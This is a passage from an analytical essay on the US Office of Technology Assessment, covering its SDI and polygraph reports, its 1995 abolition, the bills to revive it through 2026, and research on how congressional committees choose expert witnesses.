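This time the office used its whole procedure. The 21-member panel included both Carter and Seitz, who had signed the letter attacking him. Garwin and Sidney Drell, both critics of missile defence since the Safeguard debate, sat with Colin Gray, a strategist sympathetic to it, and with executives from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta. Warner, writing while the study was under way, complained that opponents of SDI outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one. His estimate does not prove bias, because if most qualified physicists doubted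 the plan, an evenly divided panel would have created false balance. But nobody had counted how many did, so neither Warner nor the OTA could show what a representative panel would look like.

The Office of Technology Assessment's resulting report, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), was much more cautious than Carter's paper. The staff wrote that they meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. They set out the arguments of supporters and sceptics in turn, and described alternative research programmes Congress could choose from, depending on what it wanted from missile defence. An appendix reprinted eleven pages of statements by administration officials, while the critics got a two-page list of their articles.

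One passage in the 1985 report still came close to Carter's conclusion. The staff pointed out that SDI did not appear to be aiming at a defence that could protect the whole population against a determined Soviet effort to overcome it. Many people thought Reagan had promised such a defence. A careful member of Congress could learn this from the report, but only by reading through a good deal of balanced exposition.

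Congress then ordered a secret study, with a public version, in a spending law for the 1986 financial year. The study was to examine whether SDI was feasible, whether it could survive an attack and whether anyone could write the software. The OTA again brought together people who strongly disagreed. They included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from a Pentagon panel on missile defence computing because he believed that nobody could ever trust the software, and Gerold Yonas, who had been SDI's chief scientist.

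The OTA delivered the secret version of its SDI report to Congress at the end of August 1987. The Pentagon then took months to agree on what the public could read. SDI's managers helped to clear most of the text, but the Defense Department would not release the last three chapters, on how the Soviet Union might defeat or destroy the system. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) included the missing chapters' tables of contents, summarised their conclusions and explained what had happened. The OTA wrote that withholding the analysis kept nothing from an enemy and "stifles rational public debate in the United States".

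In the conclusions it did publish, the Office of Technology Assessment found that, even under optimistic assumptions about the pace of work, the first system the Pentagon was considering might destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the attacking Soviet warheads. It also found a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. It pointed out that neither SDI's managers nor their contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had such systems in space.

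In 1988 the OTA contradicted the Pentagon on a major weapons programme and protested in print about censorship. Kunkle writes that the office largely steered clear of contentious issues after 1984, which may be true of its work in general but does not fit these two reports. The office seems to have become more careful about procedure, which then protected it when it disagreed with the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an Associated Press headline in 1988 called the office a "nonpartisan player".

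### The lie-detector review and the law of 1988

Particular votes are hard to trace to the missile defence reports, because members had many other reasons to support or oppose SDI. A smaller study of lie detectors had a clearer link to a law.

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more to find officials who leaked secrets. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Jack Brooks, who had rewritten the OTA's board in 1972 and now chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked the office whether the test worked. Psychologists disagreed sharply. David Raskin of the University of Utah thought it was highly accurate in criminal investigations when the examiner was competent. David Lykken of the University of Minnesota thought it wrongly labeled many truthful people as liars.

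The OTA published its answer in November 1983 as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a review of the existing research. Its main conclusion was that accuracy depended on how examiners used the test. Examiners who questioned suspects about a known crime did better than chance but made many mistakes. In the ten field studies the OTA examined, they correctly identified about 86 per cent of guilty people on average, and wrongly judged about 19 per cent of innocent people to be lying. The error rates varied widely from study to study. The OTA found that the research did not establish the test's validity for screening large numbers of employees.

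Screening is the harder case because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose one employee in 1,000 has leaked a secret and the test is right 95 per cent of the time, for the guilty and the innocent alike. It will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 999 employees, so only about one flagged person in 51 is guilty. Even a test that is right 99 per cent of the time would flag about ten innocent people for each leaker it caught.

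The OTA's neutral review of polygraph testing identified which claims the evidence supported and which it did not, rather than taking a middle position between the two camps. Five years later, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants and staff but lets them test workers they reasonably suspect in the investigation of a specific theft or similar loss. The law thus distinguishes between screening and investigating specific incidents, much as the OTA had.

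The review was only part of the reason the act passed. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests, and many states already restricted them. Congress used the OTA's evidence to limit testing by private employers, but the act exempts federal, state and local government, so it does not protect the federal employees whose testing had prompted the study.

### Did neutrality blunt dissent?

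The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained the OTA's caution in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He argued that whether experts who work for politicians become partisan depends on whom they work for. A president's adviser has one client, and loyalty is the best way to keep the job, as Lee DuBridge showed when he described himself as "a soldier" on the supersonic airliner. The OTA had clients in both parties, two chambers and dozens of committees. Almost any of them could damage it, and an election could put the minority party in charge of its budget. It survived by being useful to all of them without taking sides. Bimber therefore saw neutrality as a political strategy as well as a professional ideal, which the staff could follow while holding strong opinions of their own.

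The events of 1977 to 1984 fit his account fairly well. The office was in most danger when one senator seemed to control it, and it recovered after the board withdrew from hiring and panel selection. The Carter paper caused a second crisis because Republicans thought the OTA had taken a side. His account has limits, since neutrality did not save the office in 1995.

Critics can fairly object that this strategy weakens the advice. When a report lists an engineer's warning as one argument among several, a member who dislikes the warning can pick another. A set of options also serves some dissenters badly. For example, a physicist who thinks a weapon cannot work does not want Congress to choose among ways to fund it. An office that depends on the goodwill of every committee also has reason to avoid the subjects on which experts and politicians disagree most.

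The objection is strongest against the 1985 report, in which the staff put the most important technical point in the middle of a survey of opinions. It is much weaker against the lie-detector review and the 1988 report. In both, the OTA refused to tell Congress what to do but was willing to say that a claim was wrong or unproven. The office was most useful to dissenting experts when its staff stayed neutral about policy but still judged the evidence.

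The OTA could also have done more for the experts it overruled without giving up its neutrality. For each full assessment, its staff already wrote a memo with the main criticisms and the staff's replies. If the OTA had printed that memo at the back of the report, naming the critics who consented, every member of Congress could have seen who disagreed and why.

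## The abolition of the Office and the attempts to replace it, 1995 to 2026

In November 1994 the Republicans won the Senate and, for the first time in forty years, the House of Representatives. They had promised a smaller government and began with Congress itself. In 1995 they cut House committee staff by a third, shrank the GAO, the congressional audit agency, and closed the OTA. Other bodies have since taken over parts of the OTA's work, and members of Congress have tried several times to bring the office back.

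### The votes of 1995

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the annual spending bill for Congress and its agencies, and his bill ended the OTA's funding. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on the office's board and had once run the glass company Corning, joined Democrats to try to keep its work going on about $15 million a year, roughly 70 per cent of its existing budget. On 21 June 1995 they lost by one vote, 213 to 214, after the presiding officer closed the vote while members were still trying to vote. Democrats protested, and the House threw out the result and voted again the next day, this time backing the money by 228 to 201. The Democrats held only 203 seats, so at least two dozen Republicans must have voted to save the office.

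The attempt to save the OTA failed in the Senate, which voted 54 to 45 on 20 July to set aside an amendment from Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who had served on the office's first board. He had also asked for $15 million. Negotiators for the two chambers adopted the Senate's position. Their bill gave the office about $3.6 million to shut down, and the OTA closed on 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the bill four days later, objecting that Congress had funded itself before the rest of the government, and signed a second version in November.

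Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so the OTA "continues to exist in Federal statute", according to an article on one of the revival bills in MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Congress could restart the office under the old rules by appointing a board and funding the office.

### Why Congress closed it

Republican leaders abolished the OTA when they did because they were about to cut spending on other people's programmes and wanted to show that they had cut their own first. The saving was small, since the OTA's $21.3 million was about 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. But abolishing a whole agency made a better symbol than trimming several, and the OTA was small enough to abolish. Bimber, the political scientist who explained the office's neutrality as a survival strategy, also attributes its abolition mainly to budget politics.

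Many of the office's admirers blame ideology instead. Moran (2026) writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an article in the magazine *The American Prospect*, that the OTA's success infuriated conservatives and that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, shut it as part of the "Contract with America", the Republicans' 1994 election programme. That programme promised to cut committee staff by a third but did not mention the OTA. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Duffany (2025) a narrower explanation in *Bring back the OTA*, saying that the office had got into trouble partly through its "very high visibility work" on missile defence.

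Some Republicans certainly remembered Ashton Carter's sceptical paper of 1984. But Republicans controlled the Senate when it came out and for more than two years afterwards, and they kept funding the office. The House vote of 1995 is also hard to reconcile with a purge. Gingrich seems to have objected less to the OTA's conclusions than to the idea that Congress needed such an office. Bob Palmer, a former staff director of the House science committee, later recalled that Gingrich wanted members to deal directly with individual scientists. Each member would then pick his or her own experts, and a member who chose only congenial ones would never find out that others disagreed.

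Critics also complained that the reports were slow. A full assessment took one to two years and a Congress lasts two, so a committee could easily vote before its study arrived. The complaint was fair, but the National Academies, private scientific bodies that advise the government, take about as long, and Congress has kept ordering their reports.

Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, argues that the OTA closed because too few members ever used it. She applies a test from the Harvard researchers David Cash and William Clark, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient (relevant to the decision at hand), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process). In her view, the OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

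The 228 votes in the House are evidence against her argument, though a member can easily vote for an office he or she has never called. The treatment of the other congressional agencies supports it. The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from every member's office, came through 1995 almost unchanged. GAO lost about a quarter of its budget over two years but was too large and too useful to close. The OTA's main customers had been committee chairs, the only individual members who could request a full assessment. The House chairs had all been Democrats, and they all lost their positions in January 1995. Nearly every Republican who replaced them was running a committee for the first time, and the 73 Republican freshmen had never worked with the office at all.

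Lack of demand is therefore the best explanation of why the budget cutters chose the OTA, but much of that lack was due to the law, which kept ordinary members of Congress from ordering studies.

### GAO takes up technology assessment

GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, was the first to take up the work. Congress gave it $500,000 in the 2002 financial year for a trial assessment of biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition, at the borders. GAO reported that the technology was available but that the government had yet to decide how to use it. It estimated that adding biometrics to visas would initially cost between $1.3 billion and $2.9 billion. GAO went on to study computer security and communications at wildfires, and in 2008 Congress funded a small permanent programme.

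The larger change came in January 2019, when GAO brought its scientists and engineers together in a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with about 50 people and had more than 100 within a few years. GAO's spring 2019 plan allowed for up to 140, close to the OTA's old staff cap of 143. The team writes full technology assessments, which, like the OTA's reports, offer policy options instead of recommendations. It also advises committees directly and writes two-page explainers on subjects such as deepfakes. The explainers reach members who would not read a 200-page report, but they have little room to describe a dispute between experts.

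AI has been one of GAO's main subjects. GAO published a general assessment in 2018, then a series on AI in drug development, patient care and medical diagnosis, and in 2021 a framework for auditing government AI systems. Its April 2025 assessment of generative AI, which produces text and images, covered the technology's energy and water use and its risks to people. GAO reported that estimates of energy and water use varied because companies generally did not publish the details, and that a similar lack of information made it hard to make definitive statements about the risks. Critics outside the companies have the same difficulty. GAO has strong legal rights to federal agencies' records, but generally not to a private AI developer's internal data.

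GAO is much better at answering the agencies it examines than at answering other dissenters. Its auditing standards require it to ask the agency for comments, report them and, if it rejects an objection, explain why. The agency's letter usually appears in an appendix with GAO's reply. Warner had wanted the OTA to copy this arrangement.

GAO gives outside experts less room to disagree in print than it gives federal departments. For a technology assessment, it typically calls a meeting of specialists, often with help from the National Academies, and lists their names in the report. Some of them review the draft, and GAO then states that it incorporated their comments "as appropriate", without showing which ones it rejected. When a federal department disagrees with GAO, the report includes the department's letter and GAO's response. GAO could do the same for outside experts at almost no cost.

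A minority party can use GAO more easily than it could use the OTA. GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as the chair's, whereas the OTA's law made that member go through the chair. GAO gives requests from individual members the lowest priority and rarely has staff to spare for them.

The team has grown, but no law requires GAO to have it, so a future Comptroller General, the head of GAO, could break it up. The President nominates the Comptroller General from a list that congressional leaders help draw up, and the Senate confirms the choice. Congress had kept presidential appointees off the OTA's board to avoid this kind of presidential influence. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, which limits the danger.

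GAO's political fights also affect the team. In the spring of 2025 GAO found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had appropriated. That June the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO's budget, according to *OTA*, a page kept by CSRL, a group founded by Ralph Nader that campaigns for the office's return. The cut did not become law, and GAO kept about $812 million for 2026. In November 2026 Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that a new spending bill would give GAO nearly 6 per cent more, or about $860 million. The 2025 proposal had nothing to do with technology assessment, but the team would probably have lost many of its scientists under it.

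In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, published a draft bill to make the team permanent, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, the Comptroller General would still run the team but would consult the relevant committees before appointing its director. A committee under the House's modernisation programme had already recommended writing the team into law.

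### The research service and the National Academies

Congress had two other sources of technical advice in 1995, and both became more important after the OTA closed. Meanwhile, committees called fewer researchers to testify.

Any member of Congress can ask the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, a question and have an answer in days. Its analysts summarise the arguments on each side of an issue and do not recommend a policy. Since 2018 the public has been able to read its general reports, but the memos it writes for individual members stay confidential unless the member releases them. An expert's warning in such a memo may help that member without anyone else knowing it exists. The service also works mainly from existing research and does not bring together panels of rival specialists as the OTA did.

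The National Academies bring specialists together and let them dissent in print, a right the OTA never gave its panel members. In 2000 Congress asked the Academies to review the fuel economy standards for cars. Most of the committee concluded that making cars lighter and smaller in the 1970s and 1980s had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the car industry analyst Maryann Keller, thought the evidence too weak to support this conclusion. The report, published in 2002, includes their argument as a signed appendix. Members of Congress who wanted tighter standards could therefore read why the number most damaging to their case was in dispute.

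Such dissents are uncommon, because the Academies work hard to get their committees to agree on a text. The agreed text can hide disagreement, since a member who wins softer wording may then sign. The Academies choose the committee members themselves, and the committee debates its findings in private. Congress usually has to order a study through a law or a committee report, and an executive agency then negotiates the contract and pays for it, which is awkward when the study is about the agency's own programme.

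### The 2019 study

In its spending law for 2019, Congress ordered a review of all these sources and of whether it needed a separate body for advice on science and technology. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit institute that studies how government works, published the review in November 2019. It recommended that Congress strengthen GAO's new team and the Congressional Research Service. It also proposed a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser, who would help members find expertise and look ahead for new issues.

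The Academy did not evaluate restoring the OTA. GAO had opened its team that January with Congress's encouragement, and the Academy asked what gaps would remain after that expansion. This was a practical way to read the assignment, but it left out the comparison members most needed. House Democrats were proposing to fund the OTA that same year, and nobody had told members what a revived office would do better or worse than an enlarged GAO team, or what it would cost.

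Congress did not create the adviser either. The idea returned in July 2026 in the other draft from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). This adviser's office would direct questions to whichever existing service could best answer them, and do extra research when none could. It would help members find the right expert, but do less for experts whom no member is looking for.

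### Money without a bill, and bills without money

Because the 1972 law still stands, supporters have tried to revive the OTA through annual spending bills as well as new legislation. In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million to restart it. Sasha Moss, a former manager at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed this as "definitive proof" that Congress was acknowledging its lack of expertise (R Street Institute, *OTA gets $6M in startup funding under draft spending bill*). The Senate removed the money. Mark Takano, a California Democrat who has led most of these efforts, requested the same sum in 2024 (Takano, 2024, *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*). He and other House members repeated the request in 2025, recalling that an earlier attempt had passed in committee by voice vote but was dropped from the final law (Takano, Beyer and colleagues, 2025).

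The OTA's 1995 budget would be worth around $45 million today, so the $6 million would pay for perhaps an eighth of the old office. It could cover a director and a few dozen staff at most, who would then have to win over enough members to keep their funding in the next budget.

The separate bills would have changed how the office works. Takano and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, introduced the first in September 2019, with a Senate version from Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican. The House bill attracted 51 Democrats and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York, and died in committee. A second House bill, introduced in February 2022, had 31 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics. It also died in committee, according to LegiScan, a site that tracks bills. A third, introduced in July 2023, had the support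 of 11 Democrats in the House and a Senate version from Tillis and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat. Neither version got out of committee.

All three had the same title and the same stated purpose, to rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its duties. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) is almost word for word that of the U.S. House of Representatives' 2023 bill of the same name, apart from small corrections. Their main changes to the 1972 law are these:

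| | 1972 law | 2019 and 2023 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request a study | Committee chairs, for themselves, for the senior minority member or for a committee majority; the board; the director | Any member or committee; the board; the director |
| Choosing among requests | Left to the board | Board reviews requests; the office decides, with equal numbers for each party where practicable |
| Explaining the choice | No duty | Office tells the requester how it decided, where practicable |
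| Publication | Office may publish, with exceptions for secrecy | Office must publish the findings of completed analyses, with the same exceptions |
| Quick help | No specific clause | Briefings, informal conversations and help with bills, without board review |
| Experts' dissent | No clause | No clause |

The first change matters most to a dissenting expert. Any of the 535 voting members could take a warning to the office without a committee chair's help. Scott Perry, the Republican who in 2025 could find nobody on a witness panel to ask about loss of control over AI, could have asked the office. The board might still have given his request the lowest priority, but the office would normally have had to tell him how it reached its decision.

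The rule on equal numbers is more doubtful. It would protect the minority, but it counts requests regardless of size, so a two-page note for one party could balance a two-year study for the other. If members of one party sent in forty good requests and members of the other sent in five, a strict reading would limit the office to five for each. The director would need the flexibility that the words "to the greatest extent practicable" allow.

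The publication clause would fix less than it seems to. Most OTA reports were published without such a requirement. The secrecy exceptions would still let the Pentagon hold back chapters, as it did in 1988. The clause also covers only findings, so reviewers' objections and the office's replies could stay in an internal memo.

The provisions for quick help sensibly address Goldman's point about demand. Members who get a useful reply within a week are more likely to defend the office in a bad budget year. But an "informal conversation" is not a completed analysis, so the office would not have to publish it. If most members came to rely on conversations, the new office would be more popular than the old one but would leave a smaller official record. Publishing a short note of each question and answer, without the member's name, would prevent most of that loss.

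Two smaller clauses deserve more attention. One would have the leaders of both parties jointly appoint the board, which would make it harder for either side to pack it. The other would require the board to report each year how many requests the office had received and how many it had taken up. Similar figures for the early 1990s would make it much easier to judge whether the OTA was abolished for lack of demand.

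### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced a new version, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) names the same four House Democrats who had introduced the 2023 bill and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, who has a master's degree in AI and led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024. His support probably matters more than that of many Democrats, since the 2022 and 2023 bills had no Republican sponsors in the House.

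According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the office would have a fast track for urgent questions and the capacity for deeper, long-term assessments. The earlier bills divided the work in broadly the same way. The Federation also expects members of both parties to share in running the office and to debate issues openly. The earlier bills let any member request a study, which fits the sponsors' aim of serving Congress as a whole. Neither the Federation's statement nor the earlier bills provide for outside experts to publish their disagreement with a report, which is the plainest gap in the proposals.

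The sponsors argue that members cannot be experts in everything. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he was confident judging energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Others argue that lobbyists supply the expertise members lack. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in all. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes AI companies' lobbyists offering members ready-made bills. One would let the government block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Members need technical advice to know whether anybody could show such a risk before a model's release, and the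 people best placed to give that advice now often work for the companies.

Opponents mainly object that Congress has already replaced the OTA. GAO's technology team has more than 100 people and a budget, and the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies cover much of the rest. A new agency would compete with them for the same scientists and money. The objection has some force, and the bills of 2019 and 2023 address it by requiring the office to coordinate with GAO and the research service to avoid duplication. The Federation replies that GAO mostly evaluates existing programmes and the research service has to cover every subject before Congress. That understates the work of GAO's technology team, whose AI assessments look well beyond federal programmes. A better argument for a separate office is that Congress would have more control over it. A board of members split evenly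 between the parties would run it, its head would not be a presidential nominee, and a fight over government audits would not put its budget at risk.

Older worries about bias and delay also remain. For a Republican who remembers the Carter paper, nothing in these bills guarantees that the next such paper would be published with its critics' objections. A right to a signed dissent, like the one the National Academies give, would reassure such members.

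Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Even if it passes, the office would open only when Congress appropriated money for it, which Congress has not done since 1995.

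## How committees of the US Congress choose their witnesses

Without the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to recruit panels for them, congressional committees mostly find their own experts. Staff collect names, majority members suggest others, and the chair decides whom to invite, except for the witnesses the minority may call. This selection process distorts what the legislature learns.

A single hearing rarely reveals the effect, but researchers can see it by comparing thousands of hearings held under different conditions.

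### Who gets invited

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) compiles the records of 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings held from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. It classifies each witness by employer or organisation, which a committee can easily see when it invites the witness and a researcher can still look up decades later.

To do this they gathered more than a million names of organisations from sources such as lobbying registers, records of political donations and a list of federal agencies. They sorted the names into 18 types and matched them to the witnesses, partly by computer and partly by hand. About 3 per cent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. The rest divided as follows:

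| Type of witness | Share of witnesses (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0 |
| State and local government | 10.6 |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8 |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.4 |
| Corporations | 8.9 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5 |
| Non-profit organisations | 7.5 |
| Trade associations | 6.5 |
| Ten smaller types together | 13.9 |

About one witness in twelve came from a university or think tank. That share has risen gradually, but each chamber now hears roughly a fifth as many witnesses as it did at its peak. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in the Congress of 1977 and 1978.

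Individual committees can differ greatly from the average. Roll Call's *When We Sideline Science, Our Democracy Suffers* (2014), a commentary on the House Science Committee, reported that industry's share of the committee's witnesses had grown from 18 to 28 per cent over five Congresses, under both parties. The share of academics fell from 33 per cent in 2009–10 to less than 25 per cent in the next Congress.

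### Measuring technical testimony

The mix of employers matters only if different kinds of witness tell a committee different things. To test whether they do, Ban and colleagues measured what they call analytical information, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could prove false. For example, "This rule would cost small firms $2 million a year" is analytical, but "small firms have suffered enough" is not.

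One study of House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 counted how often each witness used any of 134 word stems and symbols, including "estim", "percent", "risk" and the dollar sign. Each witness's score was the share of their words that were on the list. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious organisations scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in testimony of average length.

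To check the keyword scores, two student assistants read pairs of paragraphs and picked the one that sounded more analytical. Their choices correlated with the scores at 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing large groups of witnesses but too rough for judging a single witness. The article's appendix, *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*, lists top-scoring statements, including one in which a witness asks whether a member meant "higher costs overall or higher costs" of some other kind.

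The score also doesn't measure accuracy. Witnesses use the same vocabulary whether their estimates are right or wrong, so a high score shows that a committee heard technical argument but not that it was sound.

In *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), Ban and colleagues report that witnesses give more analytical testimony when more members attend and speak, and less when the parties on a committee are further apart ideologically. In a set of House climate hearings they checked, the kinds of witness who scored highest for analytical testimony also cited more research.

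### When committees want experts

Ban and colleagues then used about 31,000 House hearings on legislation to test whether political conditions affect which witnesses committees invite. They first compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings on a subject for which the committee had no bill before it.

Hearings on a bill had about two more witnesses than other hearings (the average was ten), and the witnesses came from more kinds of organisation. But the share of federal officials was 7.6 percentage points lower, and the share of researchers was 1.9 points lower, a drop of about a fifth from their usual 9.3 per cent. The share from trade associations was 1.9 points higher, and the share from membership associations 3.1 points higher. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that the chair has nothing to defend before there is a bill and is free to learn, but afterwards needs allies and wants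 to know which groups will oppose it.

Technical critics are most useful once there is a bill to criticise, but by then committees give more of their time to the groups it affects. An engineer at an exploratory hearing can warn only in general terms, because there is no draft yet in which to identify a clause that will not work. Panels on bills are larger, so the number of researchers may hardly change, but they compete with more people for the members' attention.

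Party control of the government also affects who testifies. When the President and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 points from an average of about 35 per cent. Universities and think tanks gained about 2 points and witnesses from within Congress about 1. The number and variety of witnesses did not change detectably. The share of officials fell mainly on subjects the President had stressed in State of the Union addresses, and Ban and colleagues found little difference on other subjects.

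Experts from outside the government, including its critics, are more likely to be invited when the president's opponents control the House. The effect is modest, about one more researcher in every five hearings, and it depends on an election rather than on the quality of the criticism. When the president's party runs a committee, the committee may hear only from the government. On 3 March 2020 the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, Lamar Alexander, called four witnesses on the new coronavirus, all of them senior officials of a Republican administration. He said that "these four ought to be able to provide" accurate information, and that he believed most people in the United States were at low risk. The four were well qualified, but the committee was also relying on them to judge their own agencies' preparations.

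### What happened after the OTA closed

Ban and colleagues also used the closure of the OTA in 1995 to test whether committees need technical staff to find technical witnesses. The House changed hands and reorganised its committees that same year, so comparing hearings before and after 1995 would not isolate the effect of the closure. They instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event strongly affected with the change in a group that it barely affected. The change in the second group serves as an estimate of the effect of everything else that was going on.

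Researchers identified the House committees that had relied on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by counting their requests for its reports from 1990 to 1995. The Small Business Committee had made one request, while the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee had made 55. The researchers treated these two as the group hit hard by the OTA's closure and the other House committees as the comparison group. For each hearing, they calculated the percentage of witnesses who came from universities and think tanks.

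The next step was to measure the gap between the two groups in the 1987–88 Congress and how much it had changed in each of the next six Congresses.

| Congress | Change in the gap since 1987–88 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1989–90 | +0.1 |
| 1991–92 | +0.4 |
| 1993–94 | +0.6 |
| 1995–96 (OTA closes) | −4.6 |
| 1997–98 | −1.7 |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 |

The estimated effect for 1995–96 is a loss of 4.6 points in the share of research witnesses. After allowing for the subject and type of hearing, that share was 3.55 points lower than in 1987–88 in the two committees that had relied on the OTA, and 1.05 points higher in the other committees. The estimate adds these changes together because the two committees would also have gained 1.05 points if they had followed the same path as the rest.

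The method works only if the two groups of committees would have changed in the same way without the closure. Nobody can observe that, but the three small numbers before 1995 make it more believable, since the groups were not already diverging.

Researchers made up 7.3 per cent of witnesses before 1995. Ban and colleagues report a drop of at least 24 per cent because the smallest of the three falls, about 1.75 percentage points, is 24 per cent of that share. The fall of 4.6 points would be a drop of 63 per cent, or about one researcher fewer in every two hearings with ten-person panels.

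Committees invited fewer outside scientists after losing their in-house ones, although they might have been expected to invite more. Ban and colleagues suggest that the OTA's staff had helped committees navigate the scientific community, and that the remaining staff did not have time to find, check and prepare scientific witnesses.

This is the best available evidence on how the closure affected hearings, but it has several weaknesses. Only two committees were hit hard, so any other change specific to either of them after 1995 would look like an effect of the closure. The usual formulas also tend to understate statistical uncertainty when so few groups are affected. And the 24 per cent fall may be too high for these two committees. The estimates weakly suggest that they started with a larger share of researchers than the others, perhaps 11 per cent, and a fall of 1.75 points from there is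 about 15 per cent.

Every House committee also lost staff that year, which makes the effect of losing the OTA harder to isolate. The comparison removes any effect the staff cuts had on all committees equally, but not the extra harm to those that needed skilled staff to find scientists. Ban and colleagues think the loss of staff and the loss of the OTA made each other worse. The Senate also lost the OTA but made smaller staff cuts, so repeating the test on Senate committees would help separate the causes.

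The most important limitation of this evidence for studying dissent is that a witness's employer is a poor guide to their opinions. Ban and colleagues do not use affiliation to infer ideology, because organisations of the same type vary widely. A think tank may mainly campaign for a cause, and a professor may fully agree with the committee chair. The fall in research witnesses after 1995 therefore shows that these committees heard from fewer academics and think tank analysts, but not how many dissenters they lost.

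### How members question researchers

Researchers who are invited may find that members are less interested in their evidence than in making speeches. In *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper, Ban, Park and You extended the witness data to 2022 and used transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to study how members treat witnesses from universities and think tanks. They scored questions for analytical engagement and for grandstanding, which means using a question to send a political message. Members of both parties grandstanded more with research witnesses, especially those from think tanks, and on polarised subjects. Republicans consistently grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university. Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more.

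If a party's committee staff choose think tank analysts to argue the party's case, members of the other party have reason to treat them as opponents, which may explain some of the hostility witnesses face. But a university scientist with no party role gets some of the same treatment, and members who use their five minutes of questioning time to give a speech leave the scientist's point unanswered.

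*C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) splits the transcripts of 16,130 hearings from 2003 to 2022 into 3.3 million utterances and uses trained software to label the questions and answers. The software's labels matched human labels 87 per cent of the time on a sample of 800. The paper also tests whether software can identify a questioner's party from the words of the question alone. The software was right 59 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy varied by committee, from little better than chance to more than 70 per cent.

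Democrats and Republicans therefore do ask different questions, but the differences are mostly small. They do not prove bad faith, since a Democrat and a Republican can sincerely want to know different things about the same oil pipeline. The data set may be more useful for studying how members respond to experts' objections, which its makers did not address. Because it pairs each question with its answer, a researcher could check how often a member follows up on an objection and how often the next question changes the subject.

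### False balance at climate hearings

Climate change is the best-studied American case of false balance. Committees kept presenting the main scientific points as disputed after most specialists agreed on them.

McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Conservative Movement's Impact on Climate Change Policy*, counted 287 testimonies at 37 congressional hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. They focused on five scientists with links to conservative think tanks who questioned the case for concern about warming: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer. Conventional natural scientists, a group that excludes officials and people tied to industry or environmental organisations, gave 34 of the 71 testimonies in 1992. From 1995 to 1997, the five sceptics gave about as many testimonies as all the conventional natural scientists combined.

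McCright and Dunlap attribute the change to the Republican takeover of Congress, which gave the think tanks' allies control of the witness lists. Their figures only partly support this explanation. The five sceptics testified six times in total from 1995 to 1997, compared with five times in 1991 and 1992. In 1997, when the two sides testified equally often, each did so only once. The sceptics had already given a quarter of the natural scientists' testimonies in 1994, when Democrats still chaired the committees. The larger change was that committees held fewer hearings and almost stopped inviting mainstream climate scientists. A chair can therefore create false balance by leaving out witnesses who hold the majority view, as well as by promoting the minority view.

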